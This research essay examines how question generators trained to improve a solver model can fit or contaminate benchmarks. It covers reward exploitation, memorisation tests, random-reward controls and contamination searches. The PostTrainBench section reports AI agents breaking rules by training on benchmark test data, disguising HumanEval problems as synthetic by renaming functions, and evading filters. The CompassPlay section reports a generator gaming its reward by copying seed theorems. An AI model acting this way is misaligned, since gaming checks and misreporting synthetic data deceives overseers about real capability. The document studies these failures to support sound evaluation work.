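If 40% of a benchmark's questions involve quadratics, a solver that improves by 10 points on quadratics and not at all elsewhere gains 4 points overall. On an exam where only 10% of the questions involve quadratics, the same solver gains 1 point. Breaking the test score down by topic shows whether a gain is this uneven, although the results are noisy for small topics. With 20 questions on inequalities, one more correct answer raises the score on that topic by 5 points.

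Finally, a generator can fit the benchmark's style and difficulty. A benchmark may consist of short, symbolic questions such as "Solve $(x+7)/(x-2)=4$." The same equation can appear as a story: "In seven years, Maya will be four times as old as she was two years ago. How old is she?" The answer to both is 5. If practice improves accuracy much more on the first version than on the second, the solver has learned to handle a style of question. To check whether the gains depend on difficulty, the developer can sort the test questions by how often the original solver answered them correctly and compare the gains at each level. A generator fitted to a benchmark of two-step problems may improve accuracy on two-step problems but leave it unchanged, or even lower it, on longer ones.

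A single practice question may show several of these patterns at once, copying a reward question's numbers and also sharing its format, topic and style. The tests still help tell the patterns apart because each changes only one feature and keeps the others the same.

### When fitting the benchmark is legitimate

Some developers want what the benchmark measures. For example, a company might need a solver that answers support questions and use a random sample of last month's customer questions as its benchmark. The company then wants the generator to fit the benchmark's topic mix, typical length and expected form of an answer. Fitting individual items is still useless, because next month's customers will ask different questions.

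Even item fitting is legitimate when solving the items is the goal. Yoshiyama and colleagues trained a generator to help with one difficult programming problem because they wanted that problem solved. A developer in this position should report only that the solver solved the problem, not that it became a better programmer.

If a gain on the algebra benchmark also appears on the test set, it is good evidence that the solver will score better on future questions from the benchmark's authors. But it may not show that the solver has become better at algebra, depending on how much of the gain comes from the benchmark's own features.

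Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study a related problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data because a popular benchmark is multiple choice. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, and they don't regard it as malpractice. But it makes comparisons between models misleading, because one model may have had more preparation for the task. In their experiments, newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but much of that advantage disappeared once every model received the same task-specific training before the evaluation.

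Rewarding a generator with held-out benchmark accuracy automates training on the test task. The generator earns reward for any questions that prepare the solver for the benchmark, so it can learn to write multiple-choice practice even if the developer hasn't noticed that the benchmark is multiple choice.

The remedy of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can also be applied to a question generator. Suppose the original solver scores 20% on the test set and the generator-trained solver scores 26%. The developer trains a copy of each on the 400 reward questions, and the copies score 25% and 27%. The lead has fallen from six points to two, so most of the original gain was preparation that any solver could get from a few hundred benchmark questions. The remaining two points are a cautious estimate of the generator's contribution, since the extra training may also have taught the original solver some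 algebra.

Sundaram and colleagues partly make this adjustment in their main comparison. All their newly trained solvers, including those that received no generated questions, practised on the hard problems in the reward set, so they all had equal exposure to the benchmark. However, the solvers almost never answered those problems correctly, so they could learn little from them. The generated questions could still have prepared solvers for the benchmark in ways that the hard problems alone did not.

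### Specific content can travel through the reward

A generator that never sees the benchmark can learn about it only from its rewards. Thrush and colleagues ran two experiments that show how much specific content such rewards can carry. Their per-example rewards estimate how each generated text affects a solver's final loss.

**A language absent from the prompts.** Thrush and colleagues prompted a generator, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, to rephrase English Wikipedia articles while keeping their meaning. A second copy of the same model was the solver. The rewards depended on the solver's loss on a German, Spanish, French or Italian translation of LAMBADA, a collection of story passages, with a separate generator trained for each language. The prompts contained no LAMBADA passages and no mention of translation.

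Each language had roughly 5,150 passages, split into a reward set of 2,320, a validation set of 515 and a test set of 2,320. Each generator trained for 120 steps on 1,024 paraphrases per step, so it received about 123,000 rewards. When the reward calculation included a step of the Adam optimizer, the generators learned to write in the target language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the language of their outputs.

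None of the other rewards did this reliably. One used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and another gave every paraphrase in a dataset the same score, based on the solver's loss. The remaining three scored the text directly, by its similarity in meaning to the LAMBADA passages, by the number of character edits needed to turn it into one of them, or by the probability that a language classifier assigned to the target language. The classifier reward was the most direct incentive to write Spanish, but the generator satisfied it with degenerate text. By step 59, its sample output was mostly "el año en el año" ("the year in the year") repeated.

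To test whether the generated texts were useful, Thrush and colleagues trained new solvers on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each generator, far more training than the single step used to calculate the reward. The table gives the solvers' perplexity on the LAMBADA test passages. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Source of the solver's training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
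|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| One score per dataset | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
| Similarity in meaning | 135.2 | 206.8 | 95.4 | 134.9 |
| Number of edits | 130.9 | 212.8 | 94.1 | 137.5 |
| Language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Per-example reward, plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
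| Per-example reward, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| LAMBADA reward passages themselves | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The gains also appear on passages that were not used in the reward, so the generators had learned more than individual items. The texts also helped the base version of the same Llama model, which had no instruction training and had not served as the solver. Its perplexity on the Spanish test passages fell from 163 to 20. But all these passages are translated LAMBADA stories, so the results don't show whether the models improved at Spanish in general or only at predicting the kind of Spanish found in LAMBADA.

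Sample outputs suggest that the generator learned both the benchmark's story style and its language. For an article about an Armenian politician, the Spanish-trained generator at first wrote an ordinary summary in English. By step 59, it was writing dialogue between the politician and invented characters, still in English. By step 89, most of the dialogue was in Spanish.

Reading the generated questions may not reveal that a generator has fit the benchmark. The generators in the table's plain-gradient-descent rows did not switch to the target language, but their texts still cut the Spanish perplexity by about three quarters. They had learned something else that helped on the benchmark, which a check of the output language would have missed. It may have been the story style, though Thrush and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

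In the second experiment, the target was the solver's loss on the arbitrary 32-character identifier mentioned earlier, the kind of string software uses to label records. The setup was otherwise much the same, but training lasted 360 steps. The generator's initial outputs did not contain the identifier.

Samples for one article show how the generator learned it with the Adam-based reward. At step 109, the output was a string of zeros and hyphens laid out roughly like an identifier. At step 159, it was a list of identifiers that shared many characters. By step 209, the output began with a single identifier, which later samples repeated with few or no changes.

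The generator could do this because a text did not need to contain the whole identifier to earn a higher reward. A text with the right layout or a few of the right characters helped the solver a little, so the generator became more likely to write similar texts, some of which contained more of the identifier. It would have had almost no chance of guessing all 32 characters at once. With plain gradient descent, the generator did not learn to write any part of the identifier more often.

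These experiments show what a generator can learn from a strong gradient signal, but not that ordinary accuracy rewards have the same effect. The identifier run supplied about 369,000 separate rewards, all about the same 32 characters, whereas an accuracy reward depends on many different questions at once.

The run with one score per dataset is more comparable to a system like SOAR. The generator received four scores per step, 1,440 in total, compared with 800 in a full SOAR run. These scores were also more detailed than accuracy because they used the solver's loss. The generator still learned nothing about the identifier, even after Thrush and colleagues tuned its learning rate.

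That failure makes it unlikely that a few hundred accuracy scores would teach a generator the exact text of a hidden question. It is weaker evidence against the generator learning broad patterns, because specifying the identifier takes up to 128 bits of information, whereas a preference for short questions over long ones takes about one bit and affects every practice set.

### Copying as a shortcut

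Question generators exploited their rewards well before researchers used reinforcement learning to train them to improve a solver. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained a model to write a question from a passage and a marked answer. Their rewards included how well a question-answering system recovered the marked answer and the question's probability under a separate language model.

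In one example, the passage contained "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", and the answer was the two names. The human-written question asked for two founders of the United Methodist Church. The generator trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which points to the right place in the passage but is barely a question. The generator trained on the language-model reward repeated a common phrase.

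Hosking and Riedel had three people rate 300 questions for fluency and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on both rewards improved the automatic scores, but average fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and average relevance from 3.12 to 2.75. The automatic scores could be used to identify the worst questions fairly well, but were poor at distinguishing acceptable questions from good ones. Across all rated questions, relevance correlated with the question-answering score at 0.44, and fluency correlated with the language-model score at 0.36.

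Those rewards rated the question itself and did not measure whether a solver learned from it. But a reward based on a solver's gradients can also have a shortcut, as *CompassPlay* found in an experiment on theorem proving. The generator and solver were separate 7-billion-parameter models that worked in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The aim was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible.

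For each new practice theorem, the procedure was as follows:

1. The program put a target theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, in the generator's prompt.
2. The generator wrote a new theorem, and the solver made eight attempts to prove it.
3. The theorem was eligible for a reward if some, but not all, of the attempts succeeded and it was not among the easiest in the batch.
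4. The program averaged the solver's loss gradients over up to four correct proofs of the new theorem.
5. The reward was the cosine between this gradient and the gradient for the seed's own proof.

The easiest way to get a similar gradient is to restate the seed theorem. Suppose the seed is that $a+b$ is positive whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive real numbers. A generator can change the letters to $x$ and $y$, and the old proof still works with the new letters. The two gradients will be almost the same, so the reward will be close to its maximum, but the solver will learn little.

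The generator found this shortcut. *CompassPlay* counted a theorem as a copy if its token-Jaccard similarity to the seed, $J$, was above 0.8. $J$ is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, copies made up 96% of eligible theorems. With a difficulty reward, the share of copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

A separate audit checked whether the copies differed from their seeds in anything besides names. It replaced the names of theorems and variables with standard ones, removed differences in spacing and compared the results. It counted a copy as a pure renaming if it was then identical to its seed, and as a near-copy if the similarity was at least 0.9.

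| Generator's reward | Iteration | Pure renamings | Near-copies | Similarity above 0.8 before standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 39 | 77.5% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Cosine times novelty | 40 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Difficulty | 39 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

More than three quarters of the eligible theorems in the cosine run were therefore the seed under different names.

### The novelty factor

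To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplied the cosine by a novelty factor:

$$r(x)=\cos\big(g(x),g_{\text{seed}}\big)\,\big(1-J(x,x_{\text{seed}})\big).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient for the new theorem $x$, and $g_{\text{seed}}$ is the gradient for the seed's proof. Suppose a seed has 20 distinct tokens and a copy replaces one of them with a new token. The two texts share 19 of their 21 distinct tokens, so $J$ is 0.90. Even with a cosine of 1, the copy's reward is only about 0.10. A new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a $J$ of 0.3 has a reward of 0.28, so the generator does better by writing something new.

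The novelty factor worked as intended, keeping copies below 0.5% of eligible theorems from iteration 60 to iteration 150. But token overlap is a crude measure of novelty, because a theorem can have the same mathematical content in different words. The audit found more near-copies after standardising names than the raw comparison did, but this was also true with the difficulty reward, so it isn't evidence that the generator had learned to evade the novelty factor.

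An ablation tested the two parts of the reward separately. The last column gives how many more target theorems were solved than with the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Generator's reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Additional theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine times novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone prevented copying but led to fewer proofs than the difficulty reward, so the gradient comparison seems to have helped once copying was no longer rewarded. But each method had only one run, and 13.6 theorems are 0.4% of the targets, so the three methods could rank differently in a repeat. The effect on copying is much larger and much less likely to be due to chance.

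The same caution applies to the reported savings in compute. The combined reward solved as many target theorems in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But at iteration 150, the combined reward led by only 21 theorems, 2,031 to 2,010. Progress had become so slow that this lead corresponded to more than fifty iterations.

This experiment also does not show a generator copying a hidden benchmark, because the reference was a solved seed theorem in the generator's own prompt and the reward used no external benchmark. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment, which used no novelty factor, the generator never saw the reference problems. It also had little opportunity for literal copying because it wrote Python tasks instead of mathematics problems.

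Developers often include a few benchmark questions in the generator's prompt as examples of the desired style. If those questions are also in the reward set, the generator can earn reward by copying them. Using examples from a separate collection keeps the reward questions out of the prompt, but the generator may still remember published benchmark questions from its pretraining.

### Diversity and style in SOAR

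The evidence from SOAR is more reassuring on one point. A generator that had settled on a few rewarding questions would write many similar ones, and Sundaram and colleagues did not find this with their held-out reward. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct concepts in a collection. For $n$ questions, it starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between every pair and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$:

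$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all 128 questions in a sample are identical, 2 if they fall evenly into two unrelated groups of identical questions, and 128 if they have nothing in common. Sundaram and colleagues used embeddings to calculate how similar the questions were.

The untrained generator scored 34.91 for diversity. Generators trained with the held-out reward kept most of that diversity in these runs, scoring 34.66 on HARP and 31.99 on MATH, while the difficulty reward reduced the score to 10.82. Promotion questions, which SOAR used to permanently update the solver, scored 28.33 in the paper's table but 31.75 in its text.

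A high Vendi score for diversity doesn't rule out fitting to the benchmark, because the score compares the generated questions only with each other. Suppose 128 questions are split evenly among 32 unrelated topics, and the questions within each topic are identical. The score is 32 for any such set of topics, so a generator could switch to topics common in the reward benchmark without changing it. The generator could also add "Find $m+n$" to every question, which might change the embeddings, and therefore the score, very little.

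Low diversity is not a reliable sign of benchmark fitting either. The least diverse generator in this comparison was trained with the difficulty reward, which contains no information about the benchmark.

Sundaram and colleagues describe a HARP run in which the style of the questions changed. Early questions included word problems, such as finding the cost of a tarpaulin for a garden or the chance of drawing a blue or green item from a bag. After the solver had improved, the examples were shorter and contained more equations, mostly from algebra and calculus. One asked for the roots of $x^3-6x^2+11x-6$.

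This drift might mean that the generator was fitting the style of HARP's competition problems. It might also be a sensible progression, since a solver that has learned from simple word problems needs more advanced algebra next. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published examples, because they come from one run and their style hasn't been compared with that of the HARP problems.

The prompt is another possible source of benchmark patterns. It lists seven allowed topics, from prealgebra to precalculus, which are the seven subject categories of MATH. It also requires the boxed final answer that MATH uses. The untrained generator had the same prompt, so using it as the baseline keeps the prompt's influence out of the estimated effect of the reward. That influence remains if the baseline is a solver that received no generated questions.

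To test whether a change in style comes from the benchmark, a developer can train a second generator with the same prompt but shuffle the rewards among the question sets at each step. Drift that also appears in this run has another cause, such as the training algorithm. For the remaining drift, the developer can compare simple features of the generated questions, such as length, topic and the share of text in equations, with those of the reward benchmark and the transfer benchmark. If the questions become more like the reward benchmark but not the transfer benchmark, this suggests that the generator is fitting the reward benchmark, provided that these features are not part of the reward.

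## When the models have already seen the benchmark

Comparing gains on the reward set and the test set shows whether a generator has fitted individual questions, provided neither set was in the solver's earlier training data. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers, exact or reworded, appear in the data a model trained on. If the solver's pretraining text (the collection of documents a language model first learns from) included a website with the whole algebra benchmark, practice that helps the solver recall old answers will raise both scores by similar amounts. The gain will then look as if it extends to new questions.

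### How benchmark questions get in

The most common source of leakage is probably the solver's own pretraining. Public benchmarks are on the web, often with worked solutions, and are hard to remove from billions of pages.

The generator may also reproduce reward questions from memory, with or without changes, as new practice questions, even if they never appear in its prompt.

Finally, an automated pipeline that downloads training data or example questions may fetch a dataset that contains benchmark items, sometimes under another name. Developers can search generated and downloaded questions for these items, but they can't filter out what a solver has already learned.

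A held-out reward may make the problem worse. Suppose the solver can recall the answers to 60 of the 400 reward questions, but only when it writes in the style of the web pages that contained them. Practice in that style might help it recall 20 of those answers, raising accuracy by five percentage points. The generator would earn the same reward for teaching the solver to work out 20 more answers, but changing the solver's style probably takes fewer updates than teaching it a new skill. Over many rounds, the generator could come to favour questions that help the solver recall memorised answers. A gradient-based reward has the same weakness, because practice that makes a partly memorised reference solution more probable also lowers the loss.

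This is an inference, because the evidence comes from solvers that practised on existing questions, without a trained generator. SOAR is also partly protected, since its reward set contains only problems that the solver failed 128 times. That filter removes problems whose answers the solver recalls easily, but not those whose answers it could recall after a change of style.

### Asking a model to finish the question

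*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised benchmark questions by giving them only the beginning of each one. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

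The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, and the completions stop on those sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

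The result depends on how much of the question the model receives. With 80% of the text, all three models completed 4% to 5% of the LiveMathBench questions exactly, because the last few words are often predictable. Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 under the same conditions. A developer should therefore also run the test on questions newer than the model, and check whether the completion rate on the benchmark is well above the rate on those questions.

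The test takes little compute, and a developer can run it on both the generator and the solver before choosing a reward benchmark. But a low rate doesn't rule out contamination, since a model can memorise the answer or a reworded version of the question without memorising the exact question. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) also warns against relying heavily on detection.

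Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 models, one of which Huang and colleagues used for R-Zero. R-Zero's gains on older public benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of real improvement, though they aren't necessarily false. Sundaram and colleagues used a Llama model for SOAR, but not the one in the table.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a solver's benchmark score can rise even when its reward has nothing to do with correct answers. In one experiment, a coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward. Chen, Li and colleagues report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that the Qwen-Math models still made large gains on MATH-500, while several other model families did not, and base Llama models reliably got worse.

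Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding the most common wrong answer. Both rewards clearly raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it.

Much of the apparent gain came from testing the starting model with a chat template, which is fixed text that surrounds a question and marks it as a user's message. The base Qwen model had not been trained with this template and scored much lower with it. Without the template, the base model did about as well as the model after reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore measure the starting solver with the prompt that suits it best. Otherwise, the reported gain may include points that a different prompt would have given without any training.

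To test whether memorised answers explained the rest, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions that a program generates from random numbers and operations. Neither model could have seen them before. The answers often have many decimal places, so the reward gave partial credit for a close answer. For a solver's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, it was

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

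where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 200.4 instead of 200 earns about 0.80.

Wu and colleagues trained on 700 expressions and kept 300 for validation, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains at most, and these faded as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. When they inverted the reward, so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

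"Reasoning or Memorization?" concludes that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The evidence is good but not decisive, because the two tests also differ in their problems and scoring. RandomCalculation uses long arithmetic problems and gives partial credit, while MATH-500 uses competition problems scored as right or wrong.

### What later work made of the result

One proposed mechanism involves clipping, which limits how much a single training update can change the probability of each token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Wu and colleagues, building on Shao and colleagues, argue that random rewards therefore tend to reinforce tokens the model already gives a high probability, which on a memorised question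 make up the correct answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues found evidence against this mechanism. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Memorisation could still explain the gains, but it would have to be through a different mechanism.

**Solver strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues also argue that contamination alone can't explain the effect, and that solvers already strong on a dataset are more likely to benefit from random rewards. A Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, didn't gain as much.

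However, they note that both the original Llama model and the stronger model that taught it showed contamination on MATH-500. Their results therefore suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce large gains, but they don't suggest that such gains occur without it. RandomCalculation doesn't settle the question either, because a solver that is weak at long arithmetic should gain little from random rewards under both explanations.

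Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap. Suppose a solver makes $G$ attempts at a question and $n_c$ are correct. Compared with accurate rewards, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct attempts by an average of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so a strong solver loses less. But accurate rewards would have supplied the same amounts, 4 and 1.75, which leaves an average advantage of zero in both cases. The formula helps explain why strong solvers have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

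Other papers also disagree. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the earlier gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts that the training activates.

### A random-reward control and a second model family

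A higher score on a familiar benchmark doesn't prove that the solver learned from correct feedback. To measure how much of the gain requires such feedback, a developer can train another copy of the solver on the same generated questions but assign rewards by coin flip instead of checking the answers. Suppose the solver starts at 40% and reaches 48% with correct rewards and 45% with random ones. Only three of the eight points then depend on the rewards being correct. Results with random rewards vary from run to run, so the control needs several runs. Chen, Li and colleagues averaged six runs when they compared models.

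This control replaces the solver's rewards. Shuffling the generator's rewards, as described in the previous section, instead tests whether the generator learned anything from the benchmark scores. A developer who has the resources should run both controls.

The developer should also repeat the experiment with a second model family. If Qwen gains eight points and Llama gains none, the questions may have helped Qwen recall benchmark material that Llama never memorized. Or Llama may just learn less from this kind of training. On RandomCalculation, Llama trained with correct rewards still didn't beat the best of 16 attempts by the same model before training. Gains in both families don't rule out contamination either, because their developers may have trained on the same web pages. The best second model scores close to the baseline on the completion test and can still learn the skill.

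### Agents that trained on the benchmark

Contamination can also enter after pretraining, while a system collects its practice data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that had to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access. It could choose any training data and method, and could score its model on the benchmark during the run with a supplied script.

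The rules barred agents from training on benchmark test questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, or training any model other than the one supplied. A judge agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex checked the code from each run for violations. Any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

In an extended evaluation, Rank and colleagues counted 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of these were for its 12 runs on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. If each flag refers to a different run, two thirds of its HumanEval runs were flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro received no flags. These counts depend on the judge, which Rank and colleagues say may miss violations or flag runs that broke no rule.

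The agents broke the rule in several ways. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 wrote HumanEval problems into a script as supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case changed only the function names, adding "_custom" to them. It also used a public coding dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. This is harder for a judge to notice because the script shows only the dataset's name.

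In another case, Opus 4.6 checked which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. A generator that did something similar using only scores would be fitting its data to the benchmark, and a judge that reads code would find nothing to flag.

One violation may have begun as a mistake. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can call software functions with the right arguments. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has a part called "train" that contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to detect this. In its 12 ten-hour runs on BFCL, the problem affected three of the four small models. A pipeline that accepts any dataset labelled "train" would make the same error, so developers should compare a dataset's questions with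 the benchmark's before using it.

Instructions alone didn't prevent violations. The agents' logs repeatedly mentioned the ban on test data, including those of agents that later broke it.

### Safeguards in a more controlled pipeline

In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the agent less freedom. It selects datasets, writes prompts for generating new examples and proposes training settings, but a fixed program loads the data, trains the model and evaluates it. Before training on a dataset, the program checks its format and confirms that it has the required answers or tests. It also rejects health questions that contain official grading criteria or canary strings, unusual markers that benchmark creators insert to make copies easier to find.

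When the system rewrites a question, a separate step answers the new version without seeing the original answer. When it writes examples to correct the solver's mistakes, it takes those mistakes from a separate dataset, not from the benchmark. The program also records a digital fingerprint of every data source and generation method, so a developer can later check which data a run used.

These measures prevent many of the violations in PostTrainBench, but Liu and colleagues do not describe comparing the wording of the training questions with that of the benchmark questions. A correctly formatted dataset containing a few reworded HumanEval problems could therefore still pass.

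Their evaluation also reuses questions. The search scores each trial on half of most target benchmarks and uses these scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. The final score uses the complete benchmarks, including the questions from the search. In the four runs that targeted six benchmarks at once, the final and search scores differed by at most 0.8 points. If every trial used the same half, scores on the used and unused questions would differ by roughly twice that, which is still small. Reporting scores on the unused half separately would have avoided the problem.

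### Checking the generated questions

A developer can look for benchmark items in the practice data with three searches, each of which compares every generated or downloaded question with all the benchmark questions:

1. **Exact overlap.** Remove capitals and punctuation, then flag any pair of questions that share, for example, eight consecutive words. This finds copies and light edits but misses rewordings. It also flags harmless stock phrases.
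2. **Embedding similarity.** Convert each question into an embedding and retrieve the ten nearest benchmark questions. This can find a question whose words have changed but whose meaning is similar. It may miss the same problem in a different story, and it flags many different problems on the same topic.
3. **Search for reworded items.** Give a language model the ten nearest questions, along with any benchmark questions that have the same final answer, and have it judge whether the same equations solve them. This can find a problem under a new story. It misses questions that neither retrieval method finds, and the model can misjudge the rest.

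Suppose the benchmark contains this question: "A train leaves at 60 km per hour. Two hours later, a second train follows at 90 km per hour. How many hours does the second train take to catch up?" The generator writes: "Ana folds 60 leaflets every hour. Ben starts two hours after her and folds 90 every hour. How long must Ben work to draw level?"

Both questions lead to the equation

$$60(t+2)=90t,$$

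and the answer to both is 4 hours. Yet they never share more than two consecutive words. They have 7 distinct words or numbers in common out of 36, a token-Jaccard similarity of 0.19, so a filter that rejects questions above 0.8 would accept this one easily. An embedding search might miss it too, because one question is about trains and the other about leaflets. The search for matching answers would retrieve it, and a language model could then compare the equations.

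Filters for code have the same weakness. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 built a HumanEval filter that removed any text defining a function with one of about 70 names from the benchmark. Adding "_custom" to the name, as Opus 4.6 did, would get past it. Prasad and colleagues also cite earlier research in which paraphrased test questions got past string matching, and in which datasets derived from benchmarks caused contamination without exact copies.

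To find out how much the searches miss, a developer can plant known rewordings of benchmark questions among the generated questions. If the searches find 40 of 50 rewordings written by people, they probably miss about a fifth of similar ones, and more of any that are better disguised. The developer can then remove every flagged question and train a new solver on the rest. If most of the gain disappears, it probably came from the flagged questions. The comparison also needs a third solver, trained after removing the same number of unflagged questions, because training on fewer questions can also lower the score.

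### New questions and altered questions

Searching the practice data can't detect what the solver memorised in pretraining. To test for that, a developer needs questions the solver can't have seen, either written after its training data ended or altered from existing ones. Two datasets from 2024 applied these ideas to GSM8K. GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style, and GSM-Symbolic turns existing problems into templates whose names and numbers a program can change.

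**New questions** must be newer than the training data of every model in the system, including any larger model that writes answers or checks questions. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but it may be in the training data of a model from 2026, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, so it helps to compare gains instead of scores. Suppose generator training raises a solver's accuracy from 40% to 50% on 400 test questions from the old benchmark, and from 34% to 36% on 200 new ones. The starting scores differ by six points, which could be due to difficulty. But the gains are ten points and two points, so eight points of the improvement didn't appear on the new questions. If the solver's result changes on 20% of the questions in each set, the standard error of that eight-point difference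 is about 3.8 points, which makes the difference only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

Even a reliable gap has several possible causes. The solver may have recalled answers to the old benchmark, or the generator may have fitted that benchmark's topics and format. The same practice can also improve accuracy less on harder questions. Running the completion test on the old benchmark and adding a random-reward control both help separate these explanations.

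**Altered questions** keep the original topic and format, so they test more directly for memorised answers. In the train example, changing the second speed from 90 to 80 km per hour changes the answer from 4 to 6. A solver that still answers 4 has probably recalled the old answer. Counting these old answers is more informative than measuring the drop in accuracy alone, because accuracy can also drop if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. If a solver gives the old answer to 30 of 100 altered questions, and a model trained before the benchmark existed gives it to only 3, memorisation is the likely reason for the difference.

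A different test changes the wording but keeps the numbers. If accuracy falls, the solver may depend on the exact text it memorised, or it may have trouble with the new phrasing. A mistake in the alteration would also lower the score, so people should check that each altered question is still clear and still has the intended answer.

A benchmark may be contaminated even if accuracy doesn't drop when the numbers in its questions are changed, because a solver that memorised a worked solution may be able to follow the same steps with new numbers. A solver that has seen a benchmark may also still have the skill it tests. Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 models also perform well on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, where the models tested couldn't reproduce the rest of any question when given 60% of it.

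## Testing gains on other benchmarks and outside the domain

New and altered questions help reveal whether a solver is recalling memorised answers. They still resemble the reward benchmark, so they can't show how far a real gain extends. A developer can measure that by comparing the solver's gains on questions that are less and less like those in the reward benchmark.

### The test ladder

For the algebra benchmark, the tests might look like this:

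| Test | Example | What a missing gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions from the reward benchmark | The 400 test questions | The generator fitted individual reward questions |
| Another benchmark of the same skill | An algebra exam by other authors | The gain depends on the reward benchmark's format, topics or style |
| Another skill in the same domain | Geometry problems | The solver improved at algebra but not at mathematics in general |
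| Another domain | Predicting the output of Python programs | The solver improved at mathematics but not at reasoning in general |

To claim that the solver has become better at algebra, a developer needs a gain on the other algebra exam. A gain in geometry or programming would support a broader claim, but the claim about algebra doesn't depend on it. Tests in those subjects can also detect harm, since a solver that practises only algebra may get worse at other things.

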